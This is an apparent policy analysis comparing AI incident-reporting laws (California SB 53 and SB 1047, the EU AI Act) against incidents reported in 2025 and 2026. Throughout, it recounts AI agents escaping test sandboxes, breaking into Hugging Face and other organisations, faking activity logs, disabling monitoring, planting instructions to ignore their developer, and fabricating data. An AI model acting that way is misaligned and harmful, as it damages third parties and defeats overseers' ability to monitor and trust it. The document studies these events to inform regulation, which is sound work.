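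The EU also defines reportable events by harm, but its threshold is lower. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires reports without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms. The code gives cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples of a cybersecurity breach. The Act's definition does not include this category, so it is unclear whether a signatory must report a breach that leads to none of the harms listed in the Act.

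### Five test cases

Five hypothetical events show where the definitions differ. In the first, AI agents leave a test environment and break into another company, at limited cost and without injuring anyone. In the second, agents disable a developer's internal monitoring but do nothing outside the company. In the third, a thief copies a model's weights, and no injury follows. In the fourth, staff stop an agent as it tries to leave its test environment. In the fifth, a person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and the family blames the chatbot. The table classifies these events using only the wording of the laws, and a court could read some of the definitions differently.

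| Event | SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | SB 53 as of July 2025 | EU AI Act and code | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company | Doubtful; Cal OES said no in a real case | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Agents disable internal monitoring | Only with deception and a material rise in catastrophic risk | Only with deception | No | Probably |
| Stolen weights, no injury | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
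| Near miss stopped by staff | No, unless the agent's deception qualifies | No, unless the agent used deception | No | Doubtful |
| Chatbot linked to one death | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the model contributed to the death | Probably not |
| Deadline | 15 days (California); 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |

The clearest gap in the three state laws concerns stolen model weights. A government would want to know about a theft before anyone used the copy to do harm, but the laws require a report only after the theft has led to an injury, when it may be too late to find the copy.

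Whether SB 53 covers an agent that disables monitoring depends on how the agent does it. An agent that feeds its overseers false logs has used deception, but one that openly switches the monitoring off may not have, even though its developer is equally unable to monitor it. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". SB 1047 avoided the problem by basing its test on whether the controls had failed, which a developer can usually establish without interpreting a model's behaviour as deceit.

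SB 1047's wording does not clearly cover the near miss. A "critical failure" of controls sounds like something that has already gone wrong, but if staff stopped the attempt, the controls, or at least the staff, worked. It is also arguable whether such an attempt "increases" the risk of a critical harm or only reveals an existing risk. SB 53 is better drafted on this one point, because it requires only that deceptive behaviour demonstrate the increased risk.

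Only the EU's definition clearly covers a single death, and even there the company must first decide whether its model contributed. In California, the victim's family could try to argue that the developer had lost control of the model. But it is hard to describe a chatbot as out of control when it gives dangerous advice in an ordinary conversation, on a service that its developer can shut off. SB 1047 would not have helped the family much, because one death is far from mass casualties.

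### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

The first test case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for the same conclusion and says that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

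The attack clearly did not meet the categories that require injury or catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did little financial damage. The remaining category was deception, and in July Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of its conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a demonstrated, material increase in catastrophic risk, because a break-in with limited losses is far from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

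Mission Local reports that in late August the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is close to a textbook case of deceiving a developer's monitoring, so the argument that the attack was reportable is stronger than it was at the hearing. The question of catastrophic risk remains open. A developer can judge it in its own favour, and nobody outside the company reviews that judgment if the developer decides not to file a report.

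Press accounts gave a further reason for the exemption, but the statute supports it less well. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also described reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" most naturally means deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so on that reading the exclusion did not apply. Arnold and Llerena also thought the exclusion arguably did not apply.

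The exclusion is sensible because developers run tests that tempt models to deceive them, and they would have a reason to run fewer if they had to report to Cal OES every test in which a model did so. But it is hard to say where the exclusion should end. A test may measure hacking and deception together. A model in a deception test might tamper with real security logs that were never part of the exercise. Some misbehaviour also appears in training, which is not an evaluation. If developers adopt the press's broader reading, anything a model does during any test is exempt, and the public would have no way of knowing that developers were using that reading.

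Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, attributes the gap to the compromise behind the law. He told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, and that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign". In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, because an event could qualify under it in several ways. The bill's wording mostly supports him, since the agents acted autonomously and OpenAI's containment failed. However, SB 1047 also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, which is close to the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to meet under SB 53. Wiener was also running for Congress partly on AI safety, so he had an interest in showing that his original bill was right.

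The Legislature knew it had set a high bar for reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A company can comply without filing any reports, so a lack of reports at Cal OES would not show whether companies are complying.

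### High thresholds or low ones

The best argument for a high threshold is that officials have limited attention. Cal OES must review every report from developers, and if they report each odd test result, officials may miss the serious events among the trivial ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who support SB 53, say that one of the choices California must make early is how to triage incident information.

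Extending the worked example, again with invented numbers, shows when overload matters. Suppose dangerous models produce five early warning events a year and safe models produce one. Each event has the same chance p of meeting the legal definition, and developers report every event that does. Officials notice only whether any report arrived. The chance of at least one report is then h = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ if the hazard is real and f = p if it is not. Legislators gain 17h − 12f − 5, as before, unless that figure is negative, in which case they ignore the reports and gain nothing.

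| Chance that an event meets the definition (p) | Chance of a report if dangerous (h) | Chance of a report if safe (f) | Gain to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Legislators gain nothing from a very narrow definition of a reportable event, because most danger signs fall outside it, or from the broadest one, because a report arrives every year whether the models are dangerous or safe. A wide range of definitions in between helps, and the best is at about 39%, which suggests that lawmakers should avoid the extremes but need not find the perfect threshold.

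The result at the bottom of the table assumes that officials can see only whether any reports came in. If they could count the reports, they would know that the models were dangerous when they received five and safe when they received one. The gain would then be 12, the most that any reporting system could achieve in the example. Whether a low threshold informs officials or overwhelms them therefore depends largely on whether the agency has enough staff to sort the reports.

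To keep the reporting load manageable, Arnold and Llerena propose that states require short, simple reports on a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures only for narrow categories. States would choose events by how much each is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and security failures. If a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

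They also object that SB 53 has the order backwards. Determining whether a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. For the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. A "short and plain statement" need not contain any of this, so even a lower reporting threshold would bring in limited detail unless officials could ask follow-up questions and require answers.

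Industry groups also object on trade-secret grounds. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries of internal risk assessments that Cal OES collects, and that the law could "unintentionally make us less safe". The worry is reasonable for a file that describes how a model escaped its controls, but it is mainly a reason to secure the files and limit what each contains. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and a report of stolen model weights can be useful to officials without describing the weakness the thief exploited.

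The same groups complained about cost. They wanted more flexibility than 15 days, since a company may not know all the facts by then, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The right to amend a report partly addresses these concerns, and a form with four short items costs little to complete. The main expense is deciding whether an event qualifies, and a narrow but vague definition can cost more to apply than a broad, simple one. For example, a company needs less legal advice to decide whether someone copied its weights without permission than to decide whether a model used "deceptive techniques" that demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

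OpenAI has moved some way towards the critics. Its executives opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face attack, but the proposal would not cover stolen weights or disabled internal monitoring, and a duty to monitor for such conduct does not by itself require developers to report it.

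### What California gave up

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 overstates what the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 removed. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already removed the 72-hour deadline and the categories for failed controls and for autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for. The amendments removed theft of weights without injury and loss of control that damages property from the list of reportable events. Under the July 2025 text, the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents and they had imposed costs on another company. Legislators dropped that wording less than a month before Newsom signed the bill.

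A wider definition might have taught the state little about the attack itself. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, a day after finding that its agents were probably responsible, so a report due within 72 hours, let alone 15 days, might have given Cal OES nothing that it could not read in the newspapers. The state might have learned more from a report on an earlier incident. Mission Local notes that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. If OpenAI recognised the incident at the time, and if it counted as increasing the risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have required the company to tell the attorney general about three months before the press reported it. If OpenAI noticed it only later, the gain would have been smaller, or none.

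SB 1047 would also have required developers, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor each year, publish a redacted version of the audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request. An auditor could have examined how a company decided which events to report. Under SB 53, nobody outside the company now does this. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years", though this is a rough guess with nothing to check it against. SB 53 has some provisions that SB 1047 lacked, such as a channel for reports from the public and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither makes up for the missing categories of incident.

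None of this shows that legislators could have enacted a wider definition in 2025. Newsom had vetoed one bill, and Wiener's account suggests that the amendments were among his conditions for signing the next. If he would have vetoed the July text too, California lost nothing by adopting the narrower definition. Newsom's position later changed. In a September 2026 order, the news site CalMatters reported, he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The July 2025 text would have partly covered these incidents.

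## How the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 came to light

California's definition of a reportable event left out most of the AI incidents that made the news in 2026, but reporting rules may still have brought out new information. A developer may have filed a confidential report that nobody outside government has seen, or announced an incident because it expected a law to require it. To test whether the rules brought out new information, one has to check, for each known incident, who knew first, who told whom and how long it took.

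As of early December 2026, no publicly known incident had first come to light through a legally required report. Victims, outside researchers and developers revealed the incidents, sometimes many months after they happened. The largest single addition to public knowledge, OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, came out of an investigation by California's attorney general under laws much older than SB 53.

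### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology of the July attack. On 12 May an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal server that test machines used to download software. On 26 May an agent used the same server to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the server on 4 July, security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. The response leaders did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI then resumed its hacking evaluations.

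OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days, starting on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its investigators connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The public therefore learned of the break-in from the victim, five days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role.

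In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the California Department of Justice writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. This partly differs from OpenAI's own chronology. If OpenAI's chronology is right, its monitoring would have caught the agents without help, though only eight days after the attack started. If the state is right, OpenAI needed its victim to tell it about the attack, and an attack on a less observant company might never have been discovered.

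Legal deadlines would have made little difference once OpenAI knew, because it went public the next day. The voluntary accounts were also much more detailed than the brief report SB 53 requires. OpenAI published a full technical report, and on the same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

A wider duty that covered unauthorised internet access might have mattered earlier. An agent reached the internet without permission 46 days before the attack began, and somebody at OpenAI saw such behaviour within days. A state official probably would not have understood a report about it, since OpenAI's own leaders did not grasp its significance at the time. But the duty would have required someone to pass the observation up to whoever files the reports, and the people who dealt with the July crash might then have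 known about it.

### Incidents that developers announced

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an attack that nobody else seemed about to reveal. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and over the next ten days banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some officials therefore knew well before the public, which learned of the attack about two months after Anthropic first noticed the activity.

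When Anthropic made its announcement, Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 53, but the law was not yet in force. The EU's duties already applied, though nothing public connects them with the announcement. Developers were already publishing this kind of report. OpenAI had described attempts to misuse its models since early 2024, before either law applied.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their records.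 Meta has said it found a similar problem with its own systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI published a batch of smaller cases on 16 September, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). An unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore its developer into its own notes, and OpenAI found 27 altered summaries. Another model searched for leaked passwords and access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not get what it was asked for. Models uploaded files to public websites in October and January without asking the user. The earliest of these events was about eleven months old when the public heard of it.

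In October OpenAI also reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI published this although SB 53 may not have required a report. Officials could probably learn more from it about how well developers can supervise their models than from many of the reports the law does require.

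### Incidents that outsiders found

Developers were slower to disclose incidents that no victim had already reported. In May OpenAI's agents began posting messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, but the agents left roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Four researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and the Nightingale Collective, which led the work, published the findings on 4 September.

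OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developer intended), similar to examples it had already shared, whereas the Hugging Face incident was a security breach. That distinction is reasonable for a research team, but it meant that the wiki's visitors and administrators heard nothing from OpenAI.

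In June, agents also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the public learned of it in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites. California's complaint credits OpenAI and third parties together with identifying the incidents that came out after the Hugging Face incident, so it is unclear who noticed this one first.

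Government tests gave officials a rate of unrequested attacks, which a list of incidents can't provide. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with its safeguards against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on targets outside its task, without being asked to. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No real organisation was harmed, so the attacks were not incidents in any legal sense.

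| How it came out | Event | Who knew first | Time from event to first public account | Known role of a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face; an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's part in it | None |
| Developer | Espionage using Claude, detected September 2025 | Anthropic | About 2 months | None |
| Developer | Anthropic models' three breaches, from April 2026 | Anthropic, by its own account | Up to about 4 months | None |
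| Developer | Meta's case | Meta, by its own account | Unclear | None |
| Developer | OpenAI's six incidents, from October 2025 | OpenAI | Up to 11 months | None; OpenAI called the step voluntary |
| Researchers and press | German wiki, from May 2026 | OpenAI, at least weeks before publication | About 4 months | None |
| Unclear | Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | About 3 months | None |
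| Government tester | Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Published 28 September 2026 | None |
| State investigation | More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | OpenAI | Published 16 November 2026 | None |
| Legal duty to report | No publicly known case | | | |

With so few cases, the pattern could be chance, but it is easy to explain. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. By then the victim had already gone public, and other investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI. There was no such pressure in the wiki case. A reporting law is most useful in cases like the wiki, where the developer knows about the incident and outsiders are unlikely to find out, but current definitions largely leave such cases out.

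Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. After July, OpenAI reviewed past training runs with monitoring tools it had improved using what it learned from the attack. NPR reports that the company has admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Some of the old incidents it published in the autumn may have been new to OpenAI too. If so, a stricter reporting deadline would not have brought them out sooner.

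### The attorney general's inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate a company whether or not it has filed a report with Cal OES. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. In 2025 he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico.

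Bonta then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, probably on 30 September. News reports differ on whether this happened in September or October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* says that he revealed it on a Thursday (1 October), and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that he had served it "yesterday". The subpoena covered cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company generally, as well as Hugging Face. Bonta sued 47 days later.

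In its complaint, the California Department of Justice writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta publicly called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* changed this to "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". The complaint supports neither the exact number nor the word "cyber". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Some may have been as harmless as a message left on an internal server.

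OpenAI did not contest the figure in the statements that NPR, the Associated Press and CBS News quoted. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He pointed to the company's published reports and its new disclosure procedure.

The number of incidents OpenAI had already made public is less certain. One press report puts it at 27, while Focal News, a small San Francisco site, says in *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) that OpenAI's public log lists 28 events. The complaint's paragraph on the admission gives no count of public incidents, so neither figure is as well sourced as the 80. NPR gives firmer support for the general point, reporting that 80 is more than either OpenAI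 had disclosed or outside researchers had found.

If 28 is right, and if the two numbers count the same kind of thing, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the cases. But the numbers may count different things. One of the six incidents in September's disclosure covered 27 altered summaries and another covered two uploads three months apart, while the Hugging Face incident counts as one although about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's log could also include events that the company would not call a loss of control, such as a model hiding its mistakes. Subtracting 28 from 80 therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many cases the public had not heard about.

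It is also unclear whether the subpoena produced the figure. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms, but it does not say that any of these contained the figure. OpenAI could equally have given it in a meeting or a letter. The complaint does establish that OpenAI gave the figure to an office that was investigating the company, before mid-November.

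*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Focal News lists victims that the complaint describes without naming, including city, state and foreign government bodies, a law enforcement agency, schools and small businesses. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations, and if it did so fully, they know more than the public does.

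No court has ruled on the state's allegations, which it makes "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff expects to support later. The state argues that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and created a public nuisance. It seeks court orders, the return of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but courts can count violations differently.

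### Investigations and reporting duties

The admission apparently would not have come out without the inquiry, but defenders of modest reporting rules cannot credit SB 53 for it, because California could have asked OpenAI the same questions without that law. The inquiry began after a victim and a developer had announced the attack themselves, and both claims in the suit rest on general laws that California already had.

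An investigator's main advantage is being able to choose what to ask. Cal OES has to wait for a developer to file, while Bonta's office could ask about every loss of control, regardless of how the statute defines the term. That is probably why the inquiry found events that the reporting system could not. The complaint also made the number public at once, whereas SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential.

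Investigations have weaknesses that justify having a reporting duty as well. An attorney general needs a lead, and this one came from Hugging Face. If its staff had missed the intrusion or kept it quiet, Bonta might have had no reason to ask. The count became public 126 days after the agents left Hugging Face's systems, too late for officials to do anything about the incidents. It also covers only one company. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but there is no comparable figure for Anthropic, Google or Meta, so nobody can say whether 80 is high or low for a frontier developer. A reporting duty with a single definition would give officials figures they could compare.

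OpenAI also handed over little detail. Officials cannot tell from a number alone how many of the cases affected outsiders, how long the agents were loose or what stopped them, so they cannot separate serious failures from trivial ones. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to hold back. A description of how agents escaped could help an attacker, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to give its opponent no more than the law requires. Companies might be less cautious in routine reports to an agency that is not preparing a case against them.

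Other developers have probably noticed how the state used the admission. OpenAI gave the state a number, and within weeks it was among the most quoted allegations in a lawsuit. Developers now have a reason to count their own losses of control loosely, because the most forthcoming company risks giving the state the most to sue over. This is an argument for requiring reports by law, and perhaps for limiting how the state can use honest ones.

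If the lawsuit goes ahead, each side will be able to demand documents and testimony from the other, and some of that would probably become public through court filings. An early settlement could leave the 80 cases undescribed.

### How many reports officials have received

Neither Cal OES nor the EU's AI Office has published a count of the incident reports it has received. Developers in Europe report to the AI Office and to national authorities, and these reports are not public. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027.

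There are only indirect signs of what information the agencies hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers external reporting in its section on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, so the company has prepared to file reports. In September OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to The Next Web, which asked whether the AI Office was one of them. Officials may also have learned things in private conversations, which a count of reports would not include.

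Even a very small number in the forthcoming Californian summary could be informative, because no publicly known event clearly meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If Cal OES reports even one for 2026, either something serious happened that the public never heard about or a developer read the definition more broadly than the agency did. The first would be the best evidence so far for the new-information premise, but readers may be unable to tell which it was because the summary must be anonymised and aggregated.

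A zero would mean much less, since so narrow a definition makes silence likely either way.

### Whether the laws prompted voluntary disclosure

Defenders of the laws can reply that developers may have announced so much in 2026 because the laws had made disclosure normal, and because a company that has to report its worst incidents has less to lose by publishing the lesser ones. If so, the laws partly caused the voluntary announcements, and the fact that no duty was invoked does not count against the laws.

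The timing counts against the view that the mere existence of the laws prompted disclosure. The Californian and EU rules were both in operation by 1 January. OpenAI's smaller incidents dated from October onwards, Anthropic's breaches began in April, the wiki dated from May and the Australian portal from June. The public learned of all of them in the three months after Hugging Face announced its intrusion in mid-July, and of none before. If the laws alone had prompted disclosure, some of it should have come in the first half of the year. The developers may not yet have found some of these events, but OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki and still waited to disclose it until researchers had published.

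OpenAI did not credit the laws in its explanation either. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards, and that he hoped its approach would inform "shared standards and regulations". By this account, the prospect of regulation had some influence. A developer that expects stricter rules may disclose now to shape them, and SB 53 may have made stricter rules seem more likely. But demands for answers from 15 attorneys general could have created the same expectation.

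The procedure OpenAI announced is also a poor match for the legal duty. Any employee can flag a case for review, and an employee who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It also promises to lean towards disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, which is the opposite of SB 53's approach. But complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, and the company can delay details for legal or security reasons. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian portal would probably have gone on that track, so the voluntary system is slowest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders.

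The most direct evidence that the laws prompted disclosures would be internal documents in which a developer's staff cited SB 53 or the EU code as a reason to publish. The California lawsuit might bring such documents out. The kinds of events companies disclose could also be evidence. A law that encourages openness should have its strongest effect on borderline events, where a company is unsure whether it must report and publishes to be safe. Most of the 2026 disclosures were far from borderline, which suggests that something else prompted them.

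Comparing developers would help too. If companies that fall under SB 53 became more open after January while similar companies outside it did not, the law would be a likely cause. This comparison is hard to make because almost every frontier company is subject to the EU's rules, California's or both, and each has seen the others exposed. For now, the most plausible cause of the wave of disclosures is the Hugging Face attack and the scrutiny that followed.

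### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, an archive of AI-related harms and near misses that editors compile largely from news reports, listed a total of 1,361 incidents as of the first half of 2026. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new ones for 2024, about 56% more than the year before. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a much narrower list, of court cases in which someone submitted material that an AI had made up, such as nonexistent rulings. In 2026 it was growing by five or six cases a day, a pace of about 2,000 a year, which is more than the AI Incident Database's total.

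| Source | Total | What gets an event counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,361 by the first half of 2026 | Press coverage or a submission that editors accept |
| Charlotin's list of court cases | Five or six more a day in 2026 | A court record |
| OpenAI's public log | 28, according to Focal News | OpenAI's decision to publish |
| OpenAI's admission to the state | More than 80 | Questions from the attorney general |
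| Cal OES | Not published | A developer's judgment that the event meets the definition |
| EU AI Office | Not published | A developer's judgment that the event meets the definition |

Fabricated citations in court filings come to light even if the people responsible don't admit to them, because the lawyers and judges in a case check the sources and courts publish their rulings. A loss of control inside a developer's test environment may be more serious, but it leaves no such record outside the company. The number of incidents of a given type in a database mostly reflects how easily outsiders can see them, and a rising total can mean more incidents, more journalists looking for them or more people using the systems.

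The databases are also little help in measuring what reporting rules add. They draw mostly on events the press has already covered, so they are closer to an estimate of K₀, what a government would know without the rules. An incident that was reported to Cal OES and stayed confidential would not appear in them. When California publishes its summary, researchers could still use the databases as a baseline by comparing the number of 2026 entries that meet SB 53's definition with the state's count.

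## What developers publish and what they file in confidence

Incident reports are a small part of what the laws require. Developers also produce routine documents, some public and some confidential. They publish safety frameworks and model reports on their websites, where anyone can compare them with earlier versions. Summaries of internal risk and answers to regulators' questions go to a few officials, who must keep them confidential. These confidential filings are more likely to contain information that a company would not otherwise have disclosed, but outsiders have almost no way to check whether they do.

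### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

Developers began publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, most of them published after companies made voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

Approaching legal deadlines seem to have made these documents longer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines neared. But all five were already on METR's list, so the laws did not prompt any of them to publish a first framework.

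| Developer | Voluntary framework before 2026 | Change as the deadlines approached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Separate Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 |
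| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 |

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its new framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The May date for OpenAI's document is less certain because it comes from TensorFeed, a small website.

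These documents exist because of the law, but it is less clear how much of their content is new. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the bill as easy to comply with, but the Legislature made much the same finding about existing practice.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must address. Most are familiar, such as the capability levels that trigger extra precautions and the use of outside evaluators. A less common one is the risk from a company's internal use of its own models, including a model getting around oversight. The Act also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies had been able to loosen their voluntary frameworks without explanation.

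SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can comply by publishing a system card, the safety document that several companies already issued with each model.

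The main gain from this rule is probably that developers will publish their reports on time. In 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and xAI published no model card for Grok 4 until about six weeks after launch. If those models were above the Act's computing threshold, the same delays would now be violations. Comparing the gap between release and report dates before and after January 2026 would be a simple test of the rule.

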